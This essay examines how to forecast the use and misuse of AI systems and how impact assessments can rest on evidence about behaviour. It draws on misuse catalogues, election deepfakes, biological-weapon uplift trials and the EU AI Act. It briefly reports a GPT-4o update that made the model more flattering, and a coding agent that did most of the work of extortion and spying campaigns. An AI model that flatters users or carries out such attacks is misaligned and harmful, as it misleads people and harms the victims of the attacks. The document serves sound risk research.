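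An accurate average can also hide errors about individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of LLM agents cooperated much as human groups do, but the individual agents did not make decisions the way people do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a similar problem in a study of experiments on business decisions. The spread of behaviour often matters most to a forecaster, since a few heavy users can account for most of the use.

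In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) ran the test closest to a forecast of purchases. A Chinese matchmaking service uses an AI sales agent to talk to parents looking for a spouse for their adult child. Chen had 2,790 of these conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a language model read everything said so far and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then sorted the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

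| Parents who did not buy | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Simulated parents showed more interest than real ones, for example by asking the price where a real parent wrote "Busy". A company relying on the simulation would have been about right on how many people were about to pay, but would have counted almost twice as many interested people as there were. The problem was worst after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated parents and 45% of real ones were considering the offer. A company that used simulated users to choose its sales tactics would therefore tend to choose pushier ones.

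Telling the simulator that it could lose interest did not solve this. Its messages became more reluctant for every parent, which roughly corrected them for parents who did not buy but made eventual buyers seem too reluctant. The overall average was nearly right, but the simulator still did not distinguish the parents who would leave. Chen suspects that this is because language models are trained to be helpful and engaged, and their training data contains few examples of people gradually losing interest. A simulator from another company had the same fault.

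Chen says the simulator reproduced eventual buyers "almost exactly", which somewhat overstates the match. The simulated buyers' average was close to the real one, but 46.6% of their messages showed them considering the offer, compared with 33.7% of real buyers' messages. The study covers one service in one country, and only the next message rather than whole conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found simulated customers unrealistic. They were too wordy and too uniformly polite, which creates an "easy mode" for the AI agents that companies test on them.

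Simulated users are useful for finding confusing instructions or drafting survey questions. But the rates they produce, like those based on stated intentions, need to be checked against what real people did. Even a model that gets 90% of answers right can bias an estimate by about 30% if its mistakes lean the same way, according to a calculation Chen cites from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). Retention is probably the worst rate to take from a simulator, because it depends on the people who leave.

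### One shopping agent, two forecasts

Suppose a company's AI shopping agent has 50 million accounts. In a survey, 62% of respondents say they have bought something through it, but the company's logs show that 2% of accounts have completed a purchase and that one buyer in ten has bought again. These log rates match the leaked figures for shopping through Alexa.

| | Forecast from the survey | Forecast from the logs |
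|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 million | 50 million |
| Have bought something | 62%, or 31 million | 2%, or 1 million |
| Bought again | not asked | 10% of buyers, or 100,000 |

The survey estimate of 31 million buyers is 31 times the 1 million in the logs, an error of +5.0 in base-2 logarithms, and 310 times the 100,000 who came back. A company that assumes every buyer spends $300 a year will expect $9.3 billion in annual sales. If only the repeat buyers spend that much and the other 900,000 spend $50 once, its sales will be $75 million.

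The respondents may have answered honestly. As with Alexa, some may have had a loose idea of what counts as buying. Active users are also more likely to answer a survey about a product, so the 62% may be a share of active users rather than of all accounts. If the survey reached only people who had used the agent that week, and they held a tenth of the accounts, 62% of them would be 3.1 million. That is still three times the figure in the logs, but applying the share to the right group closes much of the gap.

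Suppose the company wants to forecast sales of its next agent, which will show pictures and compare prices. The old agent is the only earlier case it can use. To allow for the improvements, it might assume that five times as many account holders will buy and that buyers will be three times as likely to return. That gives 5 million buyers, of whom 1.5 million return, about a twentieth of the repeat buyers the survey suggested. The company could then run a pilot to replace the assumptions with measurements, but the pilot would have to be large. At the old rates, 10,000 people would produce only about 20 repeat buyers, and the number could range from 12 to 28 by chance alone. With 100,000 people, the expected number would be about 200 and the range about 174 to 226.

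### When past cases mislead

In November 2022 the obvious reference class for ChatGPT was earlier chatbots, including the Messenger bots that had disappointed customers. A careful forecaster using that class would have predicted a small following, as OpenAI's staff did, and the forecast would have been far too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for new technologies.

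Elton points out that forecasts based only on successful products give an upper limit, because they assume that the new product will take off too. A forecaster who includes the failures can separately estimate the chance that a product catches on and how far it will spread if it does. For ChatGPT, that might have meant a 95% chance of a small following and a 5% chance of an enormous one. Such a forecast would still have given the wrong outcome the higher probability, but it would also have given OpenAI a reason to have more computers ready.

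Reference classes also go out of date. Danish road planners based their models on data from the 1970s, when two oil crises reduced traffic. Traffic recovered in the 1980s, and the error in their forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about ten years.

A forecaster can ask what held the earlier cases back and whether that obstacle has gone. The Messenger bots failed on unexpected phrasing, while ChatGPT could handle almost any phrasing. People who shopped by voice couldn't see the products, and in 2018 that was still true of most smart speakers. But people who promote a product tend to think it is an exception, so a claimed difference should change the forecast only if someone can demonstrate it, for example by letting a few hundred strangers use the product and counting how many come back without a reminder.

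After launch, the forecaster can replace the rates borrowed from earlier products with observed ones, though some take longer to measure than others. ChatGPT's first five days showed that earlier chatbots were a poor guide to how fast it would spread, but like early sales figures for any product, they gave almost no indication of how many people would eventually use it.

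## How impact and risk assessments can use evidence on behaviour

An impact or risk assessment is a structured estimate of the effects or harms a system may have. Companies and regulators use it to decide whether to release a system and which safeguards it needs. Most harms depend on what people do with the system, so assessors are also forecasting use, even if they don't think of it that way.

Suppose a pharmacy chain is assessing a chatbot that answers questions about doses. It expects a million questions a year, and tests show that 2% of the answers are wrong, so it expects 20,000 wrong answers. The assessors also assume that customers will check the dose against the packet. If 90% do, 2,000 people a year will act on a wrong dose. If 30% do, 14,000 will. The company measured the error rate but guessed the checking rate, and the result differs by a factor of seven between these two guesses.

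### Assumptions about people

Guesses like this one often look like statements about the product or its safeguards.

| Statement in an assessment | What it assumes about people | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system is for customer service | Nobody will use it for anything else | People asked ChatGPT for personal advice far more than OpenAI had planned for |
| Users should verify important answers | They will, and they can recognise a wrong one | In the trial of medical chatbots, people chose among the suggested conditions little better than at random |
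| The system explains its answers | Explanations help people to catch errors | Explanations can make people rely on a system too much |
| A notice tells users that they are talking to an AI | The notice changes how they respond | Some people take a labelled chatbot for a human |
| Filters block harmful requests | People who meet a refusal give up | They can try another system |

A whole field of research gives reason to doubt that explanations help people work with AI systems. Researchers built tools to make the systems explain themselves, assuming this would help, but experiments later found that explanations could increase over-reliance and lead to worse decisions (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026, *Studying People to Study AI*).

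There is less evidence on notices. Krook cites an experiment in which some users still thought a chatbot was human after the researchers had told them it was a chatbot, and argues that labels may deepen trust. Some of this research predates today's chatbots, and a label may still help some people. But an assessor should test a notice on users before lowering the estimated harm because of it.

To assess deliberate misuse, the assessor also has to guess how many people want to do harm, whether they will choose this system over the tools they already have, and whether it will help them.

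### Predicted and observed misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI seems to have been roughly right about what GPT-2 could do, since people surveyed by researchers at Cornell University gave the full model's writing an average credibility of 6.91 out of 10. But propagandists didn't rush to use it. OpenAI gave no number or date, so nobody can score its warning exactly.

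Something similar happened with the 2024 elections. That January the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum named AI as one of the causes. AI fakes did appear, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported in December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

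These figures are evidence against the forecast that AI fakes would flood the campaigns. They don't refute the experts' ranking, which covered misinformation of every kind, and fact-checkers see little of what people send in private messages.

Catalogues of actual cases show more fully how people misuse AI systems. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, covers 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used abilities that the systems offer to everyone, such as imitating a voice, and most cases needed little technical skill. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money (21%) and to commit fraud (18%). In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI imitations of several colleagues. The researchers found only two attacks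 on deployed AI systems outside research and testing.

Some of the cases broke no rules, so an assessor who listed only forbidden uses would have missed them. For example, consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign used AI to invent positive news stories for its website, and activists recreated the voices of dead shooting victims to lobby Congress.

The percentages are shares of 249 tactics, so an operation that combined three tactics counts three times. Journalists also prefer striking cases, and covert operations may never reach the news, so the catalogue has the same weakness as the ranking of AI uses that came from forum posts.

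Cyberattacks accounted for only 3 of the 249 tactics that Marchal and colleagues counted, but company reports have since provided more evidence of them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although only a few of the break-ins succeeded. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, most of which were adding AI to old methods to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them.

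Companies' reports of misuse are good evidence that a kind of misuse has begun, but weak evidence of how common it is. Each company sees only its own users and decides which cases to publish, and the number of reported cases can rise because detection has improved.

Newer forecasts are easier to score. In a survey that closed in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

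The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Losses have grown by about 27% a year since 2022, when they were $10.3 billion. At that rate they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 anyway, so we could learn very little about AI from a total between the two forecasts.

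### Whether precautions explain the difference

When a predicted harm doesn't appear, an assessor can test whether precautions prevented it by looking at what happened where those precautions were missing or had ended.

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, and in November OpenAI released the original. If withholding it had been preventing a surge in automated propaganda, the surge should have come soon after the release, but nobody has documented one. The delay may still have been useful, since it gave researchers time to study how to detect the model's text.

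The evidence from the 2024 elections is more mixed. Meta said that its image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of American candidates and leaders in the month before the presidential vote. The refusals clearly prevented some images, though people who ask for a picture of a candidate aren't necessarily trying to deceive voters. But from August 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok would draw politicians with few restrictions, so people whom Meta refused could use Grok instead. Fakes still made up only a small part of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated, probably more because of low demand than because of the refusals. The effect of legal precautions is harder to judge. After the New Hampshire robocall, American regulators ruled that AI voices in unsolicited robocalls were illegal and fined the man responsible $6 million, but nobody knows how many imitators this deterred.

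To help tell whether a precaution worked or demand was overestimated, an assessor can write down two forecasts of misuse beforehand, one with the precaution and one without it. If a company expects 1,000 harmful uses a month without a filter and 100 with it, and then observes 90, the result fits the claim that the filter works. If it expected 1,000 in either case, it overestimated demand. With only one forecast, the company could attribute the result to either the filter or an overestimate.

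### What "reasonably foreseeable misuse" requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, legally requires some forecasting of behaviour. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition is broader than the one used by Marchal and colleagues, who counted only deliberate acts. For example, a company could have expected some people to confide in its customer-service chatbot during an emotional breakdown, even though they mean no harm.

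The duty applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also collect data on how the system performs throughout its life and use these data to re-evaluate the risks. A person must be able to oversee the system, and the provider must help that person stay aware of the tendency to accept a machine's output automatically. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. For an ordinary chatbot, the main requirement is to tell people they are talking to an AI.

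Krook considers this too weak for chatbots that people use as therapists. A chatbot could worsen someone's mental state over months of conversations that each look harmless, even if the person knew all along that it was an AI.

The Act doesn't list the studies that would satisfy these duties, but several kinds of evidence seem relevant. One is how people have used similar products. Krook argues that earlier launches make the problems of new chatbots foreseeable. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after it began producing Nazi propaganda. By the same argument, now that OpenAI has published data on personal conversations with ChatGPT, the maker of a general chatbot could hardly claim to be surprised by emotional use.

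Another is a test with the people who will use the system. American regulators of medical devices recommend that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each group of users operate a device. That is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If n people try a system and none makes a certain mistake, the highest rate of that mistake that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

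If none of the 15 people in a test makes a dangerous mistake, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such mistakes is still 18%. With 300 people and no mistakes, the limit is 1%. A company that wants to claim that fewer than one user in a hundred will make a dangerous mistake therefore needs to test about 300 people and see no failures.

To test human oversight, a company can add known errors to the system's output and count how many the overseer catches. It can repeat the test after release, when the overseer has seen thousands of correct answers and may have stopped looking closely. The company cannot tell from approval records alone whether the overseer could have spotted a wrong decision.

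### Three levels of evaluation

Most safety tests don't involve users at all. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate a system:

- Capability: what the system and its components do when tested on their own.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use the system, including how well it works for different groups and how it affects them.
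- Systemic impact: what happens to the economy, public institutions or the environment when many people use it.

Assessing misinformation takes different evidence at each level. A capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who they are and how the product presents the text, so measuring belief takes an experiment with users. Whether false statements damage public knowledge also depends on factors such as fact-checkers and trusted news sources, which researchers can study only in society at large. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the 2% error rate is a capability result, and the share of customers who check the packet is a human interaction result.

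Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and called evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact "rare". A more systematic review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), covered more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023 and reached the same conclusion.

More recent surveys measure related things, so they can't show exactly how common evaluations of human interaction are now. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed systems, such as persuasion, medical use and misinformation. *The 2025 AI Agent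 Index* (2026) found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 widely used AI agents it covers.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied 186 reports that developers published when releasing models. They left out effects on people, which depend on how others deploy a model. They found reporting sparse, and in some areas declining, even on matters within a developer's control, such as bias and energy use. Developers told them that they gave these disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or a rule required them. Developers are unlikely to be more forthcoming about studies of users, which cost more and can embarrass the company.

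Studies with human participants have become somewhat more common, mostly in research on weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including an OpenAI trial with 100 people in 2024, laboratory studies with eight and ten people in 2025, and the two 2026 studies of novices, one at a computer and one in a laboratory. Testing varies widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, including a trial with human participants, and none for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Bo and colleagues also point to a recent rise in large experiments on emotional reliance and flattery.

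Studies at the human-interaction level can still produce different results depending on how much of the task they include. In Anthropic's trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. An assessor with only that result would probably have expected too much uplift in the Active Site trial, where AI made no significant difference to how many novices finished.

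Capability tests can't replace evidence on behaviour. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with similar capability scores can differ in how they behave and affect people. An example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that made the model more flattering.

### Revising the forecast of an outbreak

The Active Site result shows how evidence on behaviour can change a risk estimate. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, with or without AI. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

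Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The forecasters also considered what they would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result.

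| Novices with AI who finish in the imagined trial | Median outbreak forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The 0.7% should be compared with the 0.3% in this table, which also assumes a repeat trial, not with the 0.2% that forecasters gave after the real one. A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubles the forecast risk. A simple model gives similar figures. It assumes that 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% come from things that novices' skill doesn't affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories, and that the other 0.1 grows in proportion to novices' success rate. A fivefold increase then gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the 1.3% in the table. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but their answers are consistent with about a third of the risk depending on what novices can do.

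Their responses to the real trial were less consistent. Beforehand, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to finish. Going by the table, learning that only 5% did should have cut the median risk estimate by more than half, but it fell by a third. Some may have thought 2025 models were a poor guide to 2028. People may also respond more to an imagined result than to a real one.

Counting outbreaks would hardly show whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 0.7%, because the chance of ten years without one is 97% at the lower risk and 93% at the higher. For very rare harms, assessors have to measure an earlier step, such as whether beginners can do the laboratory work.

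A trial also measures only the steps it includes. Active Site tested beginners on three tasks, so its result is weak evidence about teams of experts or about how many people want to cause an outbreak. In an article that METR published, one of the people who ran the trial warns that it may have underestimated how much models can help people who take longer to learn to use them.

### Logs, privacy and cost

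Companies have reasons not to share their usage logs. Strauss and colleagues point out that records of harm can expose a company to lawsuits. They propose giving outside researchers structured access to usage data, with legal protection for companies that provide it.

Privacy is an obstacle, since people tell chatbots things that they would not tell a researcher. One way around it is for the researcher to write the question and the company to answer it from its own logs. The pharmacy chain could count how many conversations about doses end with the customer saying that they will take a certain amount, and release only the total. It would have to withhold very small counts, which might identify someone. The researcher would also need to check the classifier on conversations that customers had agreed to share, and would still have to survey volunteers afterwards to learn what customers took.

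Experiments with people are expensive, but not always more expensive than the alternatives. The METR article puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, while two well-known biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model on the same participants adds little to the total. Time was a larger burden than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

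The METR article argues that a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a trial, limits such studies more than money does. The 93 researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues named time, funding and access to participants as the main limits. Most of them work at universities, where a budget of $1.9 million is hard to find, so both accounts may be right. Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers tended to value research with human participants less than others did, and more funding alone would not change that.

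A company can't run a year-long project before every release. The regular trials that the METR article proposes are a reasonable substitute if the company can tighten its safeguards after release. They are not a reasonable substitute for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take it back. Safeguards can take months to build, so the company should start building them before a trial shows that it needs them.

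Assessors with a small budget should first test the assumption that changes the result most. For the pharmacy, reducing the error rate from 2% to 1.8% would prevent a tenth of the harm, but the estimate of harm varies sevenfold depending on the assumption about checking.

### Entries for an assessment

For each assumption about people that matters to the result, an assessment should contain four entries:

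- The assumption, as a number or a claim that could turn out false.
- The evidence for it, preferably what people did with this system or a similar one.
- The range of values that the evidence allows, and the harm at each end.
- The observation that would revise it, with a date and a person responsible for checking.

In the first example below, the pharmacy has tested its chatbot on 200 volunteers, without real medicine, and 60 of them checked a wrong dose against the packet.

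| Assumption | Evidence | Range | Observation that would revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of customers check the dose | 60 of 200 volunteers did | 24% to 36%, so 12,800 to 15,200 people a year act on a wrong dose | A repeat test after six months gives a share outside the range |
| About 5% of novices with AI can finish the three laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 did in the Active Site trial | 1% to 13% | A repeat trial with newer models finds more than 13% |
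| Most misuse of AI needs little skill | 191 media reports from 2023 and early 2024 | Unknown, because covert operations rarely reach the news | A company finds attackers using AI for most of a skilled operation |

The range in the second row reflects the small number of people in the trial. The middle half of the forecasts for a repeat in 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That spread shows how closely the forecasters agreed, but it is much too narrow to use as the range. An assessor who wrote the third row in spring 2024 would have had to revise it by November 2025, when Anthropic reported the spying campaign.
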